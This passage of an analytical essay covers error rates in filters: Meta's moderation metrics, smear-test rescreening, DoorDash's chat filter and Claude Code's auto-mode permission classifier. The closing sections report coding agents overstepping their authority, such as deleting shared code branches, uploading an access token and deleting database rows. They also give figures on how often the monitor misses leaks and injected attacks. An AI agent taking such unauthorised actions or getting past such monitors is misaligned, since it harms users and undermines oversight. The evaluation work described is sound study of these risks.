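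Meta's figures give a rough range for the real increase in views of violent content since late 2024. If the new labelling made no difference, views tripled. If the whole rise after the first quarter, from 0.09% to 0.195%, came from reviewers recognising violations they used to overlook, they would now be finding about 2.2 times as many as before. The rate in late 2024 would then have been about 0.14% by the new standard, and the real increase since then would be about 40%. The true increase is probably between these two figures, since Meta accepts that some of the second-quarter rise was real.

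Reviewer training is a plausible explanation. Before the change in enforcement, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) had already attributed a rise in the measured rate of violent content on Facebook to better training. But if reviewers were overlooking many violations until 2025, the rates published for earlier years were too low, including the baseline Meta uses when it says most categories stayed steady.

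Meta could have measured the effect of the training by having the retrained reviewers relabel a sample from before it. It says flatly that views of Instagram content violating its nudity rules did not actually increase in the second quarter of 2025. It must have had some way of knowing this, perhaps by labelling the same views under both methods, but it published neither a comparison nor an adjusted figure.

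The clearest evidence about the filter comes from the fourth quarter of 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), adjustments to automated detection lowered the rate for violent content on Facebook from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%. If that explanation is right, the adjustments removed about a fifth of the violating views within one quarter.

In the same report, Meta said that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The next report, *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), attributes the fall in nudity on Facebook to language models used in enforcement, but its key takeaways don't mention the new labelling. This omission is unfortunate because if the model that labels the sample fails to recognise the same harmful posts as the model that filters them, it will label those posts harmless and the measured rate will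 be too low. Violent content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, as would be expected if world events caused the rise, but a labelling change that affected both services could produce the same result.

### When the policy's wording changes

YouTube's stricter gambling policy raised its measured rate. A looser policy lowers the rate, because reviewers stop counting some posts as violations.

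Suppose reviewers label 100,000 views and find 100 that break the rules, a rate of 0.10%. The company then rewrites the policy to permit the posts behind 40 of those views. The rate drops to 0.06%, although users see the same posts as before. Over the next quarter the company also relaxes its filter. Views of posts that are still forbidden rise from 60 to 90, and views of the newly permitted posts rise from 40 to 80.

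| | Labelled under the old policy | Labelled under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from before the change | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| Sample from after the change | 0.17% | 0.09% |

The company publishes the top-left figure in the first quarter and the bottom-right one in the second, so the public sees a fall from 0.10% to 0.09%. Relabelling the old sample under the new policy gives 0.06%, so views of posts forbidden under the new policy have risen by half. This comparison does not measure the growth in posts that the new policy allows. To measure that, reviewers have to label the new sample under the old policy, which gives a rise of 70%.

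The company would need to have kept the old samples, with enough context to judge them. It should also mix them with new samples and have the same reviewers label both, or a change in reviewers will distort the comparison.

This matters most for hateful conduct, because Meta loosened that policy in January 2025. EFF, an American digital-rights group, criticised the new rules as selective, particularly in allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. Meta did not list hateful conduct among the exceptions in its first report after the change, but that report compares a quarter under the old policy with one almost entirely under the new one. The rate could therefore stay steady even if content that the old policy would have forbidden increased.

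In June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a study of abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that CCDH counted 6,900 hateful comments before the enforcement change and more than 30,000 after it, while bullying and harassing comments rose from 15,700 to 39,900. According to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), a Meta spokesman replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025".

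Both claims can be true. If comments to lawmakers made up 1% of all views of hateful content, a fourfold increase in them would raise the overall rate by only 3%, too little to see in figures rounded to a hundredth of a percentage point. Meta's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because nearly all of 2025 came after the new policy. CCDH's figures are weak too, because they are counts rather than rates. Some of the increase may have come from people commenting more on politicians, but that alone would not explain why hateful comments grew so much faster than bullying.

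### Were fewer wrongful removals worth it?

Meta argues that its old filters removed a lot of legitimate speech for little benefit. If one or two removals in ten were wrong, every million removals included 100,000 to 200,000 acceptable posts. After Meta began removing less, appeals and restored posts also fell, while prevalence in most categories hardly changed. On this view, many of the posts that the old filters removed either broke no rule or would have had few viewers. EFF objected to the new hate policy but welcomed the aim of making fewer mistakes.

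However, the figures on mistakes are less impressive than they look. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* points out that Meta did not explain how it calculated the 50% reduction. Social Media Today adds that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes anyway. Meta's *False Positive Volume* likewise notes that more enforcement means more false positives even if precision is stable.

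Some arithmetic suggests that this effect was large. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%, and the first worldwide figures, for late 2025, were just above 90% and 87%. Suppose that precision in the US improved from 85% to 90%. Mistakes per removal would then fall by a third, and to cut the total number of mistakes by 75%, Meta would also have had to cut removals by more than 60%. Even if precision had started at 80%, removals would have had to fall by half. (This assumes that the US figures resemble the worldwide ones and that Meta counted mistakes in the same way throughout.)

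Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. People posted hundreds of billions of items in those three months, so 0.1% would be at least 200 million wrongful removals. The percentage of removals that were wrong, about one in ten, is much more informative.

Critics mainly object to Meta's reliance on user reports. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, argues that reports are generally less reliable than automated enforcement because they depend on individual judgement and people use the reporting tools inconsistently. The low reporting rates in Ofcom's surveys support that argument. Social Media Today also infers from a 20% drop in Meta's proactive detection of bullying that users are seeing more violations. That doesn't follow, because the proactive rate, like YouTube's detection figures, covers only content that the company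 acted on. Prevalence is a better measure of what users see, and the rise it shows for bullying is either small or hard to separate from the effect of the labelling change.

A stronger objection is that prevalence treats all views alike. Meta acknowledges that the metric assumes harm is proportional to views. A threat read only by its target counts as one view, the same as a glance at a mildly gory photo, so an increase in personal abuse could do a lot of harm without changing the rate. Meta's case seems reasonable where the policy and labelling stayed the same and prevalence was flat. It is weakest for violent content, where Meta admits to a downside. For hateful conduct, the published rates neither support nor refute it.

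Meta publishes prevalence for each policy, but its *Cross-Policy Data* gives removals, precision and false positives only as totals across policies. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the benefit and harm of the change for a single policy, for example by calculating how many wrongful removals Meta avoided for each extra view of violent content.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to report on their moderation at least once a year. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook and Instagram, must report every six months. Under Article 15(1)(e), these reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of any automated moderation.

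The Act doesn't say how to calculate these. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024), a proposal first circulated in 2023, objects that platforms could choose the test data and metric that make them look best. Literal accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is almost useless when violations are rare. The filter in the running example has an accuracy of 99.7%, and one that flagged nothing would have 99.1%.

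They propose that regulators read the phrase as precision and recall. Their legal argument draws on the history of the EU's AI Act, whose drafters built on guidelines warning that accuracy might not be the most appropriate metric for every system. They also connect each type of error to a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, since a false positive interferes with freedom of expression and a false negative leaves up content that may be discriminatory. A single score combining both types of error would hide whether a platform removes too much or too little.

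The example from January 2025 supports them. When the filter stops flagging the less severe half of its cases, its accuracy falls from 99.7% to 99.4% and its precision stays at 80%, but its recall is halved. A regulator would notice the change only by looking at recall. Wei and colleagues ask for both precision and recall. Meta's integrity reports now include precision but no estimate of recall.

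Recall is the harder of the two measures to estimate, and Wei and colleagues accept that labelling a huge random sample to do so could be a disproportionate burden on a business, which the Charter also protects. In their simulations, stratifying by classifier score, as YouTube does, greatly reduces the labelling needed. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as a violation, since the Act covers both illegal content and content that breaks a platform's own terms. If they use the platform's own terms, the platform can improve its recall by deleting a rule that its filter enforces badly.

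An outsider can't calculate recall from Meta's published rates, because the calculation requires prevalence per post and Meta reports it per view. Suppose Meta removed 1% of posts in a quarter with 90% precision. Recall would be 90% if 0.1% of the remaining posts were violations, but 48% if 1% were. The view-based rates are compatible with either, depending on how many people see the posts that Meta misses.

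### What outsiders can check

Anyone can compare Meta's successive reports, read the changes to its policies and test whether its explanations fit the numbers. Researchers can also count abuse in public comments, as CCDH did. But they can't draw a random sample of views, and Meta doesn't publish its labelled samples, so they have to rely on Meta to say whether a rate rose because content on the site changed or because reviewers labelled it differently.

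Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes how the company gave an academic advisory group confidential details of its methods for sampling, labelling and measuring violations, so that the group could publicly assess whether the metrics were accurate and meaningful. That review took place six years before the changes to reviewer training that Meta says explain many of its recent increases, and before AI had any part in the labelling. In a new review, independent reviewers could relabel a few thousand views from before and after each change, including extra views that Meta's reviewers had marked as violations.

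## Rechecking negative smear tests in cervical screening

Meta's reviewers may have overlooked many violations until the company retrained them. Medical laboratories had the same problem decades earlier, when they began to reread smear tests. In a smear test (or Pap test), a clinician collects cells from a woman's cervix, and a technician called a *screener* searches them under a microscope for abnormal ones, which can be an early sign of cancer. The screener acts as the filter, sending slides that look abnormal to a pathologist and usually reporting the rest as negative without anyone else looking at them. A miss is a slide reported as negative that contains abnormal cells, and laboratories call recall *sensitivity*.

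### The 10% rule

US regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 require a laboratory to review slides from at least 10% of the cases that its screeners interpret as negative. A supervisor or an experienced screener must finish the review before the laboratory reports the result, so a patient whose slide turns out to be abnormal can still get the right report. The laboratory must choose the cases at random from its total caseload, and they must include some from patients with an above-average risk of developing cervical cancer.

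*Informatics applied to cytology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2008) describes how laboratories select negative cases for rechecking. Software typically marks every tenth negative case entered anywhere in the laboratory. Because several screeners enter results at once, none of them can predict which of their own slides the software will pick.

In a comment to the New York State Department of Health, one respondent complained that a sample is no longer random if it has to include high-risk patients. In practice, according to the comment, laboratories reread all the negative slides from high-risk patients and draw the random 10% only from the rest. This is a stratified sample, like YouTube's, so a laboratory has to weight the results before it calculates an elusion rate.

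### Slides that no person reads

In the 1990s, the company NeoPath developed AutoPap, a machine that examines smear slides. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved it in 1995 as a second reader. According to the FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996), it was for slides that a person had already read as normal, and it was not meant to replace the rereading of high-risk patients' slides.

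In May 1998, the FDA approved a version that examined slides before a person did. The FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998) states that this version identifies up to 25% of the slides it processes successfully as needing no further review. The system also selects at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories were not to use it on slides they had designated as high risk.

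The 15% probably doesn't include cleared slides, because a second manual review implies that a person has already read the slide once, and nobody reads the cleared ones. Cleared slides also seem to fall outside the 10% rule, which covers cases that qualified individuals interpreted as negative. Under federal guidance, inspectors should ask how a laboratory ensures that it archives the correct slides, but archiving a slide doesn't reveal whether it is abnormal. Unless the manufacturer's instructions called for checking a sample of cleared slides, a laboratory could apparently follow all the rules without learning how many of those slides were abnormal.

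The evidence about cleared slides therefore came mainly from the trial before approval. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported that the trial covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, and that AutoPap produced fewer misses and fewer false alarms than standard practice at the time. If the machine cleared a quarter of those slides, about 6,250, and none was abnormal, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.05% on the elusion rate. That limit would apply only to slides like those in the trial, so a laboratory with different patients or preparation methods would need to sample its own cleared slides.

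According to the FDA, a newer system from Hologic uses an AI algorithm to help review slide images, so people still take part in the reading.

### What a 10% recheck can find

Suppose a screener reports 5,000 slides a year as negative, and 25 of them are misses. A 10% recheck covers 500 slides, which contain 2.5 misses on average. If the second reader recognises 30% of the misses they recheck, each of the 25 has a 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, chance of being found. The chance of finding none is then 0.97^25, or 47%. For a screener with 50 misses, it is still 22%.

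The table compares this recheck with three others. The last row assumes that 500 of the slides come from high-risk patients and contain 10 of the 25 misses.

| Recheck | Slides reread | Misses found on average | Chance of finding none | Chance of finding none if misses double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, perfect reader | 500 | 2.5 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 10%, reader recognises 30% | 500 | 0.75 | 47% | 22% |
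| All slides, reader recognises 30% | 5,000 | 7.5 | 0.01% | practically zero |
| All high-risk and 10% of the rest, reader recognises 30% | 950 | 3.45 | 2% | 0.03% |

With the second recheck, the laboratory could not reliably tell the two screeners apart. In about 45% of years, it would find no more misses by the worse screener than by the better one. For a part-time screener with 500 negative slides a year and the same elusion rate, it would find no misses in 93% of years. Laboratories can partly compensate by setting a higher recheck percentage in the software for individual screeners, such as new employees.

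Another option is to reread every negative slide quickly. Pantanowitz and colleagues report that, in several studies, this found misses more efficiently than a random 10% recheck, though they warn that it may be impractical for laboratories with many slides or few staff. For 5,000 negative slides, a 10% recheck requires 500 full readings, which take at least 40 hours at the US limit of 12.5 slides an hour. Quickly rereading all 5,000 takes 63 to 125 hours at 45 to 90 seconds each. Even if quick readers recognised only 15% of the misses they saw, half the rate of careful readers, the laboratory would find five times as many misses for at most about three times the reading time.

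### How much the second reader overlooks

The 30% figure comes from Renshaw, Brimo and Auger's *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (2009). They report that most laboratories using rescreening claimed a sensitivity well above 95%, whereas large blinded studies consistently found about 80%. They attribute the gap to the second readers, who recognised only 30% of misses at the lowest threshold, where even slightly unusual cells count as abnormal. Second readers recognised none at higher thresholds, where only more serious abnormalities count.

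The 80% comes from Renshaw's 2002 review of cross-over studies, in which two readers examine the same slides without knowing each other's verdict, so each reading can expose the other's misses. The 30% and 0% come from a 2001 paper by Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, who went back to the AutoPap trial and its 25,124 analysed slides. *The AutoPap System for primary screening in cervical cytology* (Wilbur, Prey and colleagues, 1998) explains that the laboratories had first processed these slides in their routine way. The machine then provided another way to find abnormal slides, including some that both the screener and the rescreener had passed.

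The evidence for the low figures thus comes from one trial, and Renshaw is citing his own work. The 0% is particularly uncertain because it is probably based on very few slides. If there were only ten seriously abnormal slides, a reader who recognises a quarter of such slides would have a 6% chance of finding none.

Even so, a second reader with a recall of about 30% would explain most of the gap between 95% and 80%. Suppose the screener in the example finds 100 abnormal slides and misses 25, so the true sensitivity is 80%. On average, the 10% recheck includes 2.5 of the missed slides, and the second reader catches 0.75 of them. The laboratory scales this up to 7.5 misses among all the negative slides and calculates a sensitivity of 100 / 107.5, or 93%. It would get 99% if it forgot to scale up, and 100% if the second reader caught none of the misses.

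Ordinary screeners find 80% of abnormal slides, but second readers recognise only 30% of those the first readers missed, probably because the missed slides are harder. Suppose that, of 100 abnormal slides, 71 are so obvious that everyone catches them and 29 are so difficult that any reader has a 30% chance of catching each one. The first reader finds about 80. The remaining 20 are all difficult, so an equally skilled second reader finds only about six of them. The second reader also knows that a colleague has already called every slide negative, which probably discourages a thorough search.

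### Checking slides before the main reading

Renshaw and colleagues recommend *rapid prescreening*, in which a checker looks quickly through all the slides before the full reading. The abnormal slides are still among them, so the laboratory can later see how many of those confirmed as abnormal the checker had flagged. Rescreening can't be tested this way, because the laboratory has already removed the slides it knows to be abnormal. Laboratories in Canada and the UK use rapid prescreening, but those in the US generally did not in 2009.

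Between November 2006 and February 2008, up to 15 screeners at McGill University's hospital laboratory in Montreal briefly checked 51,792 routine smears before the full reading. Each spent 15 to 30 minutes a day checking about 20 slides. A different screener then read each slide in full without knowing the first result. If both screeners called a slide negative, the laboratory reported it as negative. If either suspected an abnormality, the slide went to a pathologist, whose diagnosis was treated as correct.

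Suppose the two readings turn up 100 slides that a pathologist confirms as abnormal. Both readers flagged 60 of them, the full screener alone flagged 30, and the prescreener alone flagged 10. The prescreener found only 70 of the 100, so both readers probably overlooked some further slides. The laboratory therefore divides the full screener's apparent miss rate of 10% by the prescreener's recall of 0.7, which gives a corrected miss rate of 14.3% and a sensitivity of 85.7%.

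A shorter calculation gives the same answer. The prescreener found 70 abnormal slides, and the full screener also found 60 of them, or 85.7%. The 70 slides are in effect test slides, because the full screener doesn't know which ones they are.

McGill's corrected sensitivity was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight, lower than the figures from rescreening and closer to those from the blinded studies. These figures may still be too high, because the correction assumes that the slides the prescreener found are no easier than the others. With the 71 obvious slides and 29 difficult ones, two equally good readers would each find 80. The prescreener's 80 would include all 71 obvious slides and about nine difficult ones. The full screener would find about 74 of those 80, giving a corrected sensitivity of 92% when the true figure is 80%.

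Individual screeners at McGill had sensitivities ranging from 64% to 100%. Some of this spread is probably due to chance, since one screener had a total of only 281 slides. About 3% of slides at the laboratory were abnormal, so that screener would have seen about nine abnormal ones. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a screener who finds nine out of nine could still have a true sensitivity as low as 72%.

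Renshaw and colleagues also tested an indicator that is easier to measure, the percentage of slides that each screener calls abnormal. In the first eight months, its correlation with sensitivity was 0.83, so screeners who flagged few slides tended to miss more abnormal ones. In the next eight months, the correlation was only 0.28. There was no correlation among 11 screeners chosen so that their combined sensitivity was 95%, though picking the better performers was bound to weaken any correlation.

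A low flag rate may therefore identify a very poor screener, but a suitable threshold is hard to set. In the first period, a minimum rate of 2.3% perfectly separated the screeners with at least 85% sensitivity from the rest. In the second, the minimum had to be 2.7% to catch all the poor screeners, and a quarter of the adequate ones also fell below it.

### Biopsies and later cancers

Rereading can find abnormal cells only if they are on the slide. If the clinician failed to collect any, even a perfect second reader will call the slide negative. To count such misses, a laboratory needs other evidence about the patient's health.

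An early example used biopsies, in which doctors examine a piece of tissue. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* (May, 1974) reanalysed a 1964 study by Sedlis and colleagues of 24,103 women with usable smears, of whom 23,587 tested negative. Sedlis and colleagues had tissue samples from 628 of the women who tested negative, and nine showed cervical cancer or its immediate precursor. May scaled these up to an estimated 225 cases, or 0.95% of negative results. The smear test had correctly flagged only about 154 cases, so by this estimate it missed 59% of the total.

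Sedlis and colleagues had reported only elusion rates, which made the test look far better than it was. But May's 59% is imprecise, because 169 of the 225 missed cases are extrapolated from four positive biopsies. The uncertainty in that extrapolation alone gives a range of 46% to 74%. The estimate also depends on what counts as abnormal, and rises to 70% if milder abnormalities are included.

Cancer registries provide evidence on a much larger scale. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports preceding the diagnoses of invasive cervical cancer*, matched about 3 million Polish smears from 2010–2013 with the national cancer registry. They found 613 negative smears from women diagnosed with invasive cancer within 42 months. These smears were still on record as negative after any checks the laboratories had made. A random recheck would have had to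 cover about 4,800 negative slides to find one of them.

The researchers asked the laboratories for these slides, along with *blinding slides* drawn at random from each laboratory's other smears. Some laboratories had already destroyed theirs, and one refused. The final analysis covered 374 of the slides that preceded cancer and 866 blinding slides. Three senior pathologists read the mixed slides independently. They knew the purpose of the audit but not which slides came from women with cancer. A verdict counted if at least two of them agreed.

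| Experts' verdict | Negative slides that preceded cancer (374) | Blinding slides first read as normal (830) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 54.6% | 23.9% |
| Normal | 24.3% | 55.9% |
| Unsatisfactory for evaluation | 12.6% | 13.9% |
| No agreement | 8.6% | 6.4% |

Macios and colleagues conclude that misreading was the main reason for the missed cancers. The blinded review supports this, because the experts called slides that preceded cancer abnormal more than twice as often as the ordinary negative slides mixed in with them. The ratio was higher for serious abnormalities, which the experts reported in 42.5% of the slides that preceded cancer and 12.3% of the ordinary negatives.

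But the blinding slides also suggest that the experts called many normal smears abnormal. If 23.9% of all negative smears in Poland were really abnormal, screeners would have missed about 700,000 abnormal smears while finding 81,000, an implausibly low sensitivity of 10%. The experts probably expected to see many missed abnormalities, and Macios and colleagues cite evidence that some readers judge more harshly after seeing an abnormal slide. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with both error rates taken from the blinding slides, would reduce the 54.6% to about 47%.

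The experts also disagreed a good deal with each other. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for the slides that preceded cancer and 0.14 for the blinding slides, which were ordinary slides like nearly all of those in a routine recheck.

Despite these doubts, the audit gives a rough estimate of sensitivity that does not depend on a routine recheck. Screeners had flagged 1,306 smears from women who went on to develop cancer. If between 47% and 55% of the 613 negative smears were misread, the screeners recognised about 80% of the smears that contained visible abnormalities. This is close to the figure from the blinded studies, though the match may be partly luck.

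At least two experts confirmed 91 of the negative slides as normal, so better reading would probably not have prevented those misses. The cancer may have developed after the smear, or the clinician may not have collected the abnormal cells. Women with adenocarcinoma had nearly four times the odds of a truly negative smear compared with women who had the most common type of cervical cancer. This fits the second explanation, because adenocarcinoma typically starts higher in the cervical canal.

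Later cancers can take years to reveal a failing screener, and they reveal only the misses that were followed by cancer. US laboratories also use a somewhat earlier signal: when a new smear shows a high-grade abnormality or cancer, they must recheck the patient's negative smears from the previous five years. A reader who knows why an old slide is being rechecked may well see more in it than the first screener could reasonably have seen. Mixing in other slides, so that the reader doesn't know which ones prompted the review, would show how much more.

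Many countries are replacing the smear with a test for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, but they still use smears to follow up positive results. Poland has kept its audit and changed how it picks the experts. For the first full round, the head of the screening programme's coordinating centre chose three of the country's most respected pathologists. For the next, the organisers chose the experts who scored best in a test on a standard set of slides.

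## Two-stage filters in AI products

In McGill's laboratory, every slide got a quick look and then a full reading. Companies that screen messages or commands with language models often can't afford to check every case twice, so a fast, cheap first stage permits most cases and only the rest go to a slower, more accurate model.

The drawback is that the second stage never receives the violations that the first stage misses. The stages' recall rates multiply, as in document review, so if the first stage catches 90% of violations, even a perfect second stage can't raise the filter's recall above 90%. The second stage's records don't reveal these misses, because they cover only the cases that the first stage flagged. Engineers therefore tend to make the first stage flag anything remotely suspicious for the second stage, and accept that most of it will be harmless.

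### DoorDash's message filter

The food-delivery company DoorDash uses a two-stage filter to screen chat between customers and couriers. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025), a post by one of its engineers, describes how the system developed. At first, a free outside moderation service cleared about 90% of messages, and two language models screened the rest. After several months, DoorDash used some 10 million results from this system to train its own small classifier, which became the new first stage. If the classifier flags a message as suspicious, a language model scores it from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. DoorDash can then block the message or let the courier cancel the delivery.

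It isn't clear how many messages reach the language model. The 2025 post says the classifier alone handles 99.8% of them. In a 2026 talk, also titled *SafeChat*, Pereira said that less than 10% go on to the language model. With over 4 million messages a day, the language model could be checking anywhere from about 8,000 to about 400,000 of them daily.

Pereira also said the team usually learns of a miss when someone complains. A safety agent passes the message on, and the engineers work out which stage failed. Before the latest retraining, the first stage had been clearing a style of abusive wording as obviously safe. The language model never received those messages, so it could not catch them even if it could understand the wording. Pereira had to collect examples and retrain the classifier on them.

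According to Pereira in *After It Works*, the summary of another talk, DoorDash also retrains the classifier on the language model's judgements. That should reduce the number of harmless messages the classifier passes on. But if the language model judges only the messages the classifier flags, the new training data will contain none of the classifier's misses. DoorDash could fix this by also sending the language model a random one in 1,000 of the cleared messages. If the classifier clears 3.6 million messages a day, that adds 3,600, or about 1%, to the 400,000 the language model already handles. This wouldn't slow the chat, because messages can be delivered before they are audited.

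DoorDash has done something like this for images. For two weeks it ran every image through an outside service, and staff reviewed the flagged images and a sample of the unflagged ones. Pereira reports that the service raised too many false alarms but doesn't say how many violations the unflagged sample contained. For chat, Pereira mentions only an early "random analysis" and gives no figures.

The company tests new prompts on past messages that people have labelled. Pereira considers about 1,000 labels enough, partly because people who had to label more began to answer carelessly. That may be plenty for comparing two prompts. But if one cleared message in 10,000 were a miss, a random sample of 1,000 cleared messages would contain no misses about nine times out of ten.

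Incidents of verbal abuse fell by about half after DoorDash introduced the filter. This is decent evidence that the filter helps, but it gives little idea of how much abuse still gets through, since many people never report it.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a language model that edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. It originally asked the user to approve each command or change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, users accepted 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Recent versions start most interactive sessions in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

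Auto mode is mainly meant to catch *overeager* actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

An action can get permission in four ways:

1. A rule allows it. The built-in rules cover tools that only read or search. Users can add rules of their own, but auto mode suspends any that are broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
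2. It edits a file inside the project, where the user can review the change later. Edits to certain sensitive files go to the classifier instead.
3. The first stage permits it. A language model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, and gives a one-word verdict without any reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. The second stage clears it. If the first stage flags an action, the same model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and often overturns the first verdict.

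The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the output of the agent's tools, which might contain hostile instructions. If the second stage upholds the block, the agent looks for another way to do the task. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### The published error rates

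Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Actions | What it measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also overturns some correct flags. In the synthetic set, the first stage missed 18 leaks and the second stage let through another 39, so most of the misses had reached the second stage. When Anthropic examined misses, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

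The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure because it comes from mistakes agents actually made. But the classifier missed only nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should see, so the rate on new cases may well be higher.

The selection of the 52 actions is another reason for caution. Each came from a session in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to recognise, like the abnormal smears that second readers mostly overlooked.

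Even a precise miss rate wouldn't be enough to calculate the elusion rate, which also depends on how often agents take overeager actions. If one in every 100 actions that reach the classifier is overeager, a 17% miss rate means about 1,700 misses per million actions. If one in 10,000 is overeager, it means about 17. Neither set of known violations can show which frequency is closer to the real one, because Anthropic chose how many violations to include.

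The classifier wrongly blocked about 40 of the 10,000 real actions, but Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checked the rest for misses. If reviewers had checked them all and found none, the rule of three would have put the elusion rate below about 0.03%, at least for work like that of Anthropic's staff.

The classifier's error rates also leave out actions that never reach it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode as a whole with 128 prompts for tasks such as deploying software. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but deliberately left the permitted scope or the level of risk vague. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits inside the project that the classifier never judged.

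Auto mode permitted 81% of the actions that it should have blocked. Its classifier permitted 70% of the ones it judged. So out of every 100 actions that auto mode should have blocked, about 36 never reached the classifier, and the classifier permitted about 45 of the remaining 64.

This was a stress test, and Ji and colleagues say it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from a very different mix of tasks. The classifier also blocked 32% of the harmless actions it judged, 80 times its rate on ordinary work, so both harmful and harmless actions were evidently hard to classify in these tasks. The share of actions that skip the classifier will also differ in ordinary work, but an audit that samples only the classifier's decisions would miss all of those actions.

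### Dangerous commands planted in ordinary sessions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test comparing auto mode with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was looking for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands.

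| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands and the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. They had none of their own files at stake and may have been less careful than usual, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

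The 89% is less certain because the article doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used, and a different selection might have given a different rate. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the article, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests. But he points out that it still let through 11% of the commands, and he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

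Applied here, the method McGill used for smears would estimate auto mode's recall from the 143 commands that testers blocked. Auto mode blocked 137 of those, or 96%, but its recall on all the commands was only 89%. The estimate is too high because the commands that people noticed were also easier for the classifier to catch.

For the same reason, a human check on the commands that auto mode permitted would have added little. Testers blocked only six of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. An audit by reviewers who paid no more attention than these testers would find very few of the misses.

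Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of these attacks, Apollo tried others that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, seen and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks make this a fairer test of the improvement than the 52 overeager actions would be, but Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

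A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with the permission checks switched off. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly all the attacks without the checks, so the test gives almost no information about what the filter would miss.

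### Flagged sessions from consenting accounts

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also examined customer sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, drawn only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

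This is useful evidence about flagged sessions, but it isn't a random sample of what auto mode permits. Neither percentage includes harmful sessions that the pipeline didn't flag. The comparison also depends on how often the pipeline flags each kind of session, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose it flags 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and do more. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking.

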